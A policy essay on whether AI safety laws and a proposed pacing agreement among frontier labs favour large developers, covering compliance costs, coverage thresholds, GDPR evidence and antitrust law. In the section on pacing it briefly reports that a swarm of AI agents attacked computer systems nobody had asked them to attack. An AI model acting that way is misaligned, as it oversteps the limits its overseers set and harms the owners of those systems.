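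A charge that rises with revenue avoids this problem. If the charge were 2% of revenue above $500 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay nothing, one with $600 million would pay $2 million, and one with $68 billion would pay $1.35 billion. A safety test is harder to scale down than a levy, although a government could pay for smaller firms' tests or give them a few years to comply.

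Percentages of revenue can mislead when start-ups rely on investors' money. A start-up with revenue of $50 million that has just raised $1 billion would spend 20% of its revenue on the $10 million duty, but only 1% of the money it raised. For a lab with no product yet, the percentage of revenue is meaningless. A better measure is the cost of the duty relative to the firm's annual spending and remaining cash.

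### Evidence from other industries

Across American business as a whole, mid-sized firms spend the largest share of their wage bill on regulatory compliance. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates this share using data on jobs at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average was between 1.3% and 3.3%, depending on what counts as compliance. The share peaked at firms with around 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. These figures imply that the share was about a quarter higher at the largest firms than at the smallest.

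Both parts of this pattern fit the example above. Trebbi and colleagues found that exemptions help explain why the burden is light for the smallest firms, and that large firms save money by giving compliance work to specialists. They found no evidence that inspectors' treatment of small firms played a sizable part. These results count against the idea that regulation generally weighs most on the smallest firms. But they cover only existing firms and don't separately measure the initial cost of learning the rules, which may stop some firms from starting.

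French labour law shows that a sharp size threshold can reduce innovation. Before 2018, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and spend a minimum share of its revenue on training, among other duties (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021, *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations*). The same economists found that the share of firms that innovate fell sharply just below the threshold, where growth would bring a firm under the extra rules. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the regulation lowered total innovation by about 5.4%, with the loss confined to incremental innovation. A start-up that hopes to overtake the frontier labs may therefore worry less about a threshold than one that sells small improvements, since a breakthrough would be worth far more than the cost of compliance.

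Rules can also protect existing firms by making it more expensive to enter the market. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, found that the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act did this in the cement industry. Buyers and sellers of cement lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion, before counting any benefit from cleaner air. Ryan also found that a static analysis, which ignores how firms enter, leave and expand, gets the direction of the effect on existing firms wrong. Compliance costs alone may therefore be a misleading guide to who gains from an AI rule.

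#### The EU's data protection law

The most detailed evidence from a digital industry comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and limits how companies use personal data. Websites use outside suppliers for advertising, audience measurement and other services, many of whom handle visitors' data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 websites used during 2018. One week after the law took effect, sites used about 15% fewer suppliers on average.

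Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. After a week, the index had risen 17% for all suppliers, from 146 to 171, and 25% for advertising suppliers. When a website that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Google and Facebook account for the whole increase, since concentration among the other suppliers fell by 6%.

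This happened largely because websites chose to keep the biggest suppliers. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a large supplier may offer a better product or a lower risk of breaking the law. The same could happen in AI if business customers trust a large lab's compliance more than a start-up's, even if the rule costs the start-up very little.

Most of the change did not last. By the end of 2018, overall concentration was within 1% of its level before the law, although advertising was still 6% more concentrated and social media tools were about 4% less concentrated. A strictly enforced law might have had a larger lasting effect. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have returned to their old habits. There was also no good control group of unaffected websites, which makes the figures for the first week more reliable than those for the end of the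 year.

The evidence on apps is more dramatic but weaker. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. The apps that disappeared had only about 3.3% of the market between them, so their competitors had few customers to gain. The fall in new apps was probably more important. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so some of the missing apps would have succeeded.

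Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the old apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced new technical requirements, and it later took down apps that did not meet them. More than a month before the law took effect, over 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, and Apple's store had no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's clean-ups but thought they came too early or too late to explain the exits.

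Other comparisons don't show whether the law or a purge by Google made the apps disappear. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, as did 38% to 50% of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU. Either a worldwide purge or a law that affected developers everywhere would produce this pattern. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as those that did not, but Google was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules.

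The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google does not control. But this does not show that large developers gained at the expense of small ones, because the figures count apps and do not group them by company size. A rule on AI could likewise do most of its damage by keeping new firms from starting, which a count of existing firms would miss.

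#### A rule that favoured the smallest firms

The oil import limit that Stigler criticised did not favour the largest refiners. In the second half of 1959, the smallest refineries received a quota equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest received 3.8%. The largest refiners could import 75.7% of what an earlier voluntary scheme had allowed them. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more political influence than their market share would give them. Consumers still paid billions of dollars more for oil. An industry can therefore obtain a rule that harms the public without making its largest firms more dominant.

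### When a firm gains from a good rule

In the subscription example, the large firm gains $100 million a month. Customers lose $205.5 million, mostly through the higher price, and the small rivals lose $18.5 million. The net cost is $124 million a month. If the rule prevents more than $124 million a month in harm from fraud or accidents, society is better off with it, even though the large firm gains. If it prevents less, the rule is bad, and it would still be bad if the large firm lost money too.

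According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. Large drug companies, for example, can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective much more easily than small ones can, but few people would conclude that companies should be free to sell untested drugs. A government should treat the advantage to large firms as a drawback of the rule, weigh it against the benefits, and reduce it where possible.

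A firm's gain from a rule is not good evidence that its support is insincere. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a lab cares about safety or only about profit. If both types of lab would support a profitable safety rule nine times out of ten, the lab's support leaves the odds unchanged. Support for a rule that would cost the lab money is more informative. If a lab that cares about safety would back such a rule six times out of ten and a purely profit-seeking lab only once, support raises the chance that the lab cares about safety from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. But this support may be weaker evidence if the lab expects that the rule will never pass, because the lab then doesn't expect to lose any money.

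### Four questions to ask about a rule

These questions help to show whether a rule favours large firms. None is enough alone, and the answers can point in different directions.

- **Who is covered?** An exemption for small firms usually weakens the large firms' advantage, but mid-sized firms may suffer if the full cost arrives at a single threshold. It is also worth checking whether large customers will demand the same audits from exempt suppliers, because the exemption is then worth much less than it seems.
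- **Is the cost fixed or proportional?** A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's budget. A cost that rises with revenue or use is more even, although a large firm may still meet it more cheaply through automation.
- **Does the rule bind at the frontier or below it?** A rule binds if it makes a firm do something that it would not have done anyway. A limit on only the most capable models holds back the leaders and gives followers time to catch up. A testing rule that the leaders already meet binds only on the followers. The answer can change over time, since a threshold fixed in FLOPs reaches smaller developers as compute gets cheaper.
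- **Could a design less harmful to rivals meet the same aim?** Stigler's tariff is one example of an alternative. Yandle gives another, from rules that made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, when a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction much more cheaply. If a cheaper design exists and the large firms oppose it, that is some evidence that they value the harm to their rivals. A clumsy design alone is weaker evidence, because regulators often prefer uniform rules that are easy to enforce.

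## Which developers AI safety laws cover and what compliance costs them

American AI safety laws apply only to developers above a coverage threshold, a level of training compute, revenue or spending that few AI companies reach. A law that exempts smaller rivals usually does little to raise their costs. Critics who think these laws protect the leaders therefore have to show that the laws hurt exempt firms anyway or will eventually cover them.

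### The main laws and bills

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOPs must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it must also publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. These requirements and definitions are taken from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis written shortly before the bill became law.

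Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments gave it the same thresholds as California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the remaining differences. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires developers to register, lets its regulator write detailed rules, and allows fines of $3 million for repeat violations, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 that also requires outside audits.

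The EU's AI Act has much lower thresholds and no revenue test. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes basic duties for general-purpose models above 10²³ FLOPs and heavier duties for those above 10²⁵. The EU's AI Office can also apply the heavier duties to a smaller model if it considers the model risky enough.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. In July they introduced its rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). One of its supporters pushed for a committee session on the bill in September (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But by the middle of that month, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee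 over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

Anthropic published a proposal for a federal law in June 2026, which Quartz summarised. It is the only one of the six that would apply to a company with either high revenue or high spending.

| Law or proposal | Coverage threshold | Main duties | Status |
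|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ FLOPs; heavier duties above $500m revenue | Model reports and incident reports; large developers add a safety framework and risk summaries | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Similar, with faster incident reports and registration | Signed December 2025, later amended |
| AI Act (EU) | 10²³ FLOPs; heavier duties above 10²⁵ | Documentation and copyright policy; then model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Enacted 2024 |
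| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ FLOPs and $50m revenue; heavier duties for large developers | Similar to SB 53, plus an audit every six months for large developers | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ FLOPs; heavier duties at two levels of revenue and spending | Model reports and incident reports; then a framework and yearly audit; then continuous outside assessment | Introduced July 2026 |
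| Anthropic's proposal | 10²⁵ FLOPs, and either $500m AI revenue or $1bn AI research spending | Safety tests, an independent evaluator and a security programme; government may block a release | Company proposal, June 2026 |

### Which companies fall in each tier

Compute thresholds are hard for outsiders to apply because labs rarely publish how much compute they used. CSIS cites a count by Epoch AI, a research group, which in May 2026 listed only xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as above 10²⁶ FLOPs. CSIS concludes that SB 53's heavier duties would cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is almost certainly too few companies, since Anthropic and Google have matched or beaten the listed models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) gives a more realistic list, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the labs that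 would face audits under the Great American AI Act.

The same Epoch count includes about fifteen models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOPs. All would fall in the EU's heavier category, whatever their developers' revenue. Anthropic's proposal uses the same compute threshold but would exempt any of those developers that meet neither of its financial criteria.

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Developers in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

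| Tier | Revenue and spending over 36 months | Added duties | Likely members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Transparency and incident reports | Any developer past 10²⁶ FLOPs |
| Large | Over $50m revenue and at least $1bn AI development spending | Published framework, yearly audit, registration | Few or none so far |
| Very large | Over $5bn revenue and at least $10bn AI development spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body | OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, SpaceX (xAI), probably Meta |

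The last column is an inference from the companies' finances. OpenAI and Anthropic each take in more than $5 billion a quarter. OpenAI's costs were about $21 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and half of that would meet the spending test, although the cost of running models for customers doesn't count. Meta would meet the spending test if development made up a tenth of its planned capital spending for 2026. SpaceX's rent from Anthropic reaches $5 billion in four months, and affiliates' revenue counts under the bill. Amazon and Microsoft are rich enough for the top tier, but would belong there only if they had trained a model above the compute threshold themselves.

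The middle tier may be empty because a developer that can afford to train at the frontier usually has much more than $1 billion to spend. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", which seems correct for now.

### Revenue thresholds and rich labs without sales

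SB 53 originally had no revenue threshold. The same California committee added one of $100 million in July 2025 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to its earlier staff analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Lawmakers had raised the threshold to $500 million by September, and the committee's analysis from that month lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", mostly from business and technology associations.

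The higher threshold helped developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, who now have to file only the short report. Epoch counted no such developer that had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOPs, so the change probably exempted nobody at the time. The other concessions mattered more to the largest companies. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for yearly audits from 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to change who was covered. This history does not fit the theory that large labs wrote the law to burden smaller ones, because the bill became easier on both mid-sized and large firms.

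A revenue threshold can exclude a well-funded lab that sells nothing. Under SB 53, a lab that raised $5 billion, trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs and used it only for its own research would have to report serious incidents. It wouldn't need a safety framework, and the short report would be due only when it released the model. Under the Great American AI Act, the lab would have no obligations, because the draft covers only developers with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in 2025 before it had a product, could be such a lab if it trained a model past the compute threshold.

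The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) solves only part of this problem. The bill sets no minimum revenue for its lowest tier, so the lab in the example would have to report incidents. It also counts spending whether or not the company's accounts treat the money as an investment. But the heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a lab that spends $5 billion and earns nothing would not have to produce the framework or undergo the audit. Anthropic's proposal would cover that lab because meeting either of its tests is enough. Changing "and" to "or" in the FRONTIER Act would close the gap, but at the bill's revenue threshold of $50 million over three years, it would also bring in developers with modest sales and much smaller budgets. A better fix would be to let high spending alone trigger the heavier duties.

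### What compliance costs

There are few good estimates of what these laws cost. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests that AI legislation could cost billions of dollars across the economy, but calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". As an experiment, the paper asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours of work required by California's privacy rules and a federal reporting rule for AI, but not by SB 53. Privacy rules apply to companies in every industry, so their total cost is a poor guide to the cost of a law for a few labs.

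As a rough estimate, suppose a developer employs twenty compliance specialists at $400,000 each and pays $2 million for an audit, or $10 million a year in total. Training one model with 10²⁶ FLOPs costs about $140 million at the prices used earlier. A year of compliance would therefore cost about 7% as much as one such run, and a smaller share of the developer's whole budget. That is unlikely to stop a company that can already afford the run.

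At the EU's higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOPs, a training run costs about $14 million, so a duty costing $10 million would add 71%. At the lower threshold, 10²³ FLOPs, a run costs only $140,000. The EU's duties at that level are much lighter, but a start-up that sells access to such a model still has to prepare technical documentation and a copyright policy. If that took one employee three months, the salary could easily equal a third of the training cost.

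The leading labs pay less than $10 million in extra costs because they already do much of the work. CSIS finds that major developers had already adopted many of the same measures in their own safety policies. SB 53 also lets labs include their report in the system card they usually publish with a new model. Meeting only the minimum requirements can be very cheap. Bullock (2026), a lawyer who studies AI risk, says in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI satisfies SB 53 with a "barebones framework" that describes its practices only in general terms. Bullock thinks the state has no realistic way to demand more.

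Audits would probably cost more if regulators made them strict. Under the Illinois law, companies choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the Commerce Department license the organisations that assess the very large developers and check that those organisations are independent of the industry. Qualified auditors may be scarce at first. California's July draft delayed audits until 2030 to give the profession time to grow. If the largest labs hired most of the experts, a mid-sized developer might have to pay more or wait longer for its yearly audit.

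### Whether exempt firms suffer anyway

In January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited the exemptions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a way to protect small companies that are unlikely to build frontier models. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, replied that start-ups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them higher compliance costs. Frazier gives no figures, but the start-ups could be right for several reasons.

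A jump in duties at a revenue threshold can discourage growth, but the jump in SB 53 is small. If the safety framework and risk summaries cost $5 million a year, a company just above the threshold would spend 1% of its revenue on them. It would recover that with $10 million of new sales if it kept half of each extra dollar, so few AI companies would give up much growth to avoid the duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company at the bottom of the middle tier has spent an average of at least $333 million a year on AI development, so duties costing $10 million would add about 3%. The company would have 90 days after crossing the threshold to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and every developer would have at least a year from the bill's enactment.

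Customers may demand more than the law requires. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that SB 53 in effect sets a national standard, because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to follow different safety practices in different states. A bank or hospital might then expect a safety framework from every supplier, including exempt ones. This is plausible because many websites kept Google and dropped its smaller competitors after the EU's data protection law took effect. A start-up that builds its product on Claude or GPT can show customers what Anthropic or OpenAI has published about the model, but one that trains its own model would have to write the documents itself. This cost would fall mainly on the start-ups that compete most directly with the labs, even if the law exempts them.

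Cheaper training will bring more developers over a fixed compute threshold. If the cost halves every two years, a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs will cost $17.5 million after six years instead of $140 million. A duty that costs $10 million to meet would then add 57% to the cost of the run. SB 53 protects small developers from this mainly through its revenue threshold, which would still limit them to the short report. That report needs little more than a release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. From 2027 a state department will recommend changes to the thresholds each year, but only the legislature can make them.

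The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This protects small developers from rising costs, if the department acts in time. But a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

#### Modified open-weight models

Small companies often start from an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. The FRONTIER Act could cover some of them by accident, because its definition of a model's compute includes "the original training run" as well as any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A start-up might download a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to train and add 10²¹ FLOPs of its own. The resulting model would be above the Act's threshold if the original run counts,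 even though the start-up contributed only about 0.001% of the compute, and far below it if only the start-up's own training counts.

The second reading seems closer to the sponsors' aim of regulating the largest developers, but the text is ambiguous. This matters more here than under the Great American AI Act, whose $50 million revenue minimum would have exempted most such start-ups. The sponsors removed that minimum to reach well-funded labs without sales, but they may also have exposed small companies to duties. The report this bill requires from the lowest tier includes risk assessments, which SB 53 requires only from large developers. A sentence excluding compute spent by someone else would solve the problem.

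SB 53 also adds up the compute for training and later modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). A mistake in that total matters less here because the law requires only a short report. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have covered distilled models that cost as little as $5 million in compute if the developer had spent at least $100 million on compute overall. CSIS thinks legislators added the clause in response to DeepSeek, whose R1 model was reportedly very cheap to train. They later removed it. The EU places duties on companies that fine-tune models, but CSIS describes these as light transparency requirements.

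### Regulating large companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes covering developers based on their size instead of a compute threshold. Its sample text would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

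They argue mainly that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more time and compute on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that California had just considered. A company could also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and none of them would be covered.

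Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include failed training runs, or the compute it used to generate artificial training data. Each state could answer differently, and a developer near the threshold would have an incentive to choose the most convenient method. A law that instead covered models with dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

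Some risks come from how a company operates rather than from a particular model. A lab might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. A rule for the whole company can deal with such failures. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a high spending threshold would spare start-ups and reduce the pressure towards market concentration. This part of their case is convincing, because a start-up that fine-tuned an open-weight model would be exempt, however much compute the original developer had used, and a rich lab without sales would be covered.

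The main objection to regulation by company is that a small company might build something dangerous. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024, he similarly warned that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. The objection applies even more clearly to a threshold based on spending than to one based on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that regulation by company should be the only kind, and a government could add narrow rules that apply to everyone for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

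A spending threshold also needs updating. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that the United States had five to ten frontier developers. The leaders' budgets have grown so quickly that a company spending $1 billion a year may soon be a challenger. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers are better suited to this growth, because the most expensive duties begin at $10 billion over three years and the Commerce Department can raise that figure.

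### Which rules burden leaders and which burden challengers

Of the American measures, the FRONTIER Act would burden the leading developers most. Only the very large developers would need continuous outside assessment, and the assessors could see unredacted records at any time. If the assessment cost $50 million a year, that would be about 1.5% of the AI development budget of a company just large enough to fall in this group. Smaller rivals would not bear this cost, which is close to the case in which a large firm's costs rise and its exempt rivals can take its customers.

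The bill's emergency powers could cost developers far more than its audits. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it for up to 45 days under a provisional order and up to 90 days under a final one, which the Secretary could renew after a new finding. If an order stopped all of Anthropic's models for 45 days, the company would lose up to $8.3 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue. Alphabet would still have its search and advertising businesses. The leading companies are the most likely to receive an order because they build the most capable models, but an independent lab or a start-up with a single product would find it much harder to survive one.

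Anthropic's proposal would also put most of its burden on the leading developers. It sets a lower compute threshold than the FRONTIER Act, but its financial tests exclude small developers. It would let the government block a dangerous release and would base fines on global revenue. The FRONTIER Act instead allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its reporting and audit rules, though courts need not impose the maximum. At that maximum, a violation that lasted a year would cost $365 million, which is about 0.5% of annual revenue for a company the size of Anthropic but 73% for one with revenue of $500 million.

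SB 53 and the RAISE Act cost the leaders little and most challengers almost nothing directly. The greater risk for a covered challenger is that many states pass slightly different versions, since each adds a fixed cost. Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, would reduce that cost. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is limited to state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. The Great American AI Act would have preempted more broadly, with a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

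The EU's rules weigh most heavily on challengers, because their stricter duties begin at a tenth of the American compute threshold and apply regardless of a developer's revenue. A European start-up that spends about $28 million training a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and secure it against theft. California's SB 53 would not cover the same start-up.

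## Judging an agreement among leading labs to slow down

The laws and bills described so far give each developer its own duties. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier labs backed an agreement among labs to improve their models more slowly, which they call pacing. Such an agreement could both make a catastrophe less likely and raise the labs' profits, as holding back did in the earlier two-firm example. Customers would wait just as long for a better product whether the labs slowed down out of fear or to save money, so the terms of an agreement are a better guide to its effects than the signers' motives.

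### What the labs have proposed and signed

Dario Amodei, who proposed the agreement, argued for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Under his plan, each lab would first give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

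Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Slowing down together avoids this, and members of a cartel give one another the same assurance. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably within days, and Axios reported in December that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also backed the call.

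On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors should oversee the whole process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

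The accord does not limit the speed of development and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as a success. Nvidia could sign it without much risk to its sales. A real slowdown might have reduced those sales, because labs that trained fewer models would probably buy fewer chips.

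Amodei went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts:

- Labs would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
- Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
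- A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next.
- Labs could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety had kept up.

### Who gains from a common speed limit

Suppose a lab working at full speed makes one point of progress a month. The leader's best model is at 12 points, a close follower's at 10 and a distant challenger's at 0. The labs then accept a limit of half speed for a year. The table shows where each would finish under three versions of the limit. The months in brackets show how long a lab would then need, under the same rule, to reach the leader's year-end level.

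| Rule | Leader | Close follower | Distant challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 24 | 22 (2 months) | 12 (12 months) |
| Half speed for every lab | 18 | 16 (4 months) | 6 (24 months) |
| Half speed only above 12 points | 18 | 17 (2 months) | 12 (12 months) |
| Half speed only for the leading model | 18 | 18 (level) | 12 (6 months) |

If every lab has to go at half speed, the gaps in points stay the same but take twice as long to close. The leader can sell the best model for four months, instead of two, before the follower matches it. This version of the agreement is best for the leader and worst for the challenger, which ends the year with 6 points instead of 12 even though its models are far behind the frontier.

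If the limit applies only above 12 points, the best model's level when the agreement starts, the challenger improves as fast as it would have without the limit and finishes 6 points behind the leader instead of 12, while the follower finishes 1 point behind instead of 2. If the limit instead moves up with the leading model, so that only the leader has to slow down, the follower catches up with the leader after four months and the challenger does so after two years.

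A firm that is short of money might welcome a limit whatever its position in the race. OpenAI's costs are roughly $21 billion a quarter. If 25% of that went to developing new models and a limit halved this spending, OpenAI would save $2.6 billion a quarter, or about 24% of its operating loss. It would save less if it had already signed contracts for the compute, and nothing if it moved the compute to safety research.

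Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was "currently winning" the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Slowing every lab to half speed would have suited Anthropic, particularly because leads in AI usually last only months. But Anthropic's advantage doesn't explain why Altman and Musk responded favourably, since such a rule would have kept their labs behind for longer. They may have feared an accident or wanted to spend less. They may also have expected that no binding limit would follow, in which case supporting a slowdown would not have held their labs back.

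Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". Whether the wait helps the leader or its followers depends on which model the new one is compared with. If it is compared with the same lab's previous model, every lab has to wait and the leader stays ahead. If it is compared with the best model already in use at any lab, only the leader has to wait.

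Letting other labs catch up is good for competition but may be bad for safety. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up". In Gan's model, labs also race harder when there are more of them. A government could ease the conflict between competition and safety by letting trailing labs move at full speed until they reach the frontier, then requiring them to pass the same tests as the leader.

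Labs outside the agreement limit how long it can last. In the example, an outsider that starts 6 points behind and keeps going at full speed catches the half-speed leader after a year. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group thinks a slowdown probably needs an international deal. If the group is right, an agreement among American labs alone would end before they could do most of the safety work that justifies it.

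### How antitrust law treats the agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that companies cannot defend them by giving a good reason. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, as Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). A pause resembles one because competing labs would agree not to develop or release products.

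Safety may not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with frontier AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the labs, but a company's lawyers could hardly rely on that.

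The legal risk also depends on how the labs organise a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a lab stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and that other labs then stop work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a contract between the labs is much riskier. In a middle version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold up its rivals' products. Firm commitments and penalties make a pause more effective, but they also help to prove that the labs had an agreement.

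Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also discusses joint safety tests, sharing incident reports, and sharing compute for safety work. Labs can do all of this without holding back a product, though they still have to be careful with commercially sensitive information.

#### The first lawsuit

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's first essay appeared. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim harm to paying subscribers. The Sherman Act triples damages. If slower progress made a subscription worth $1 a month less to 50 million people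 for a year, they would lose $600 million and the labs would owe $1.8 billion.

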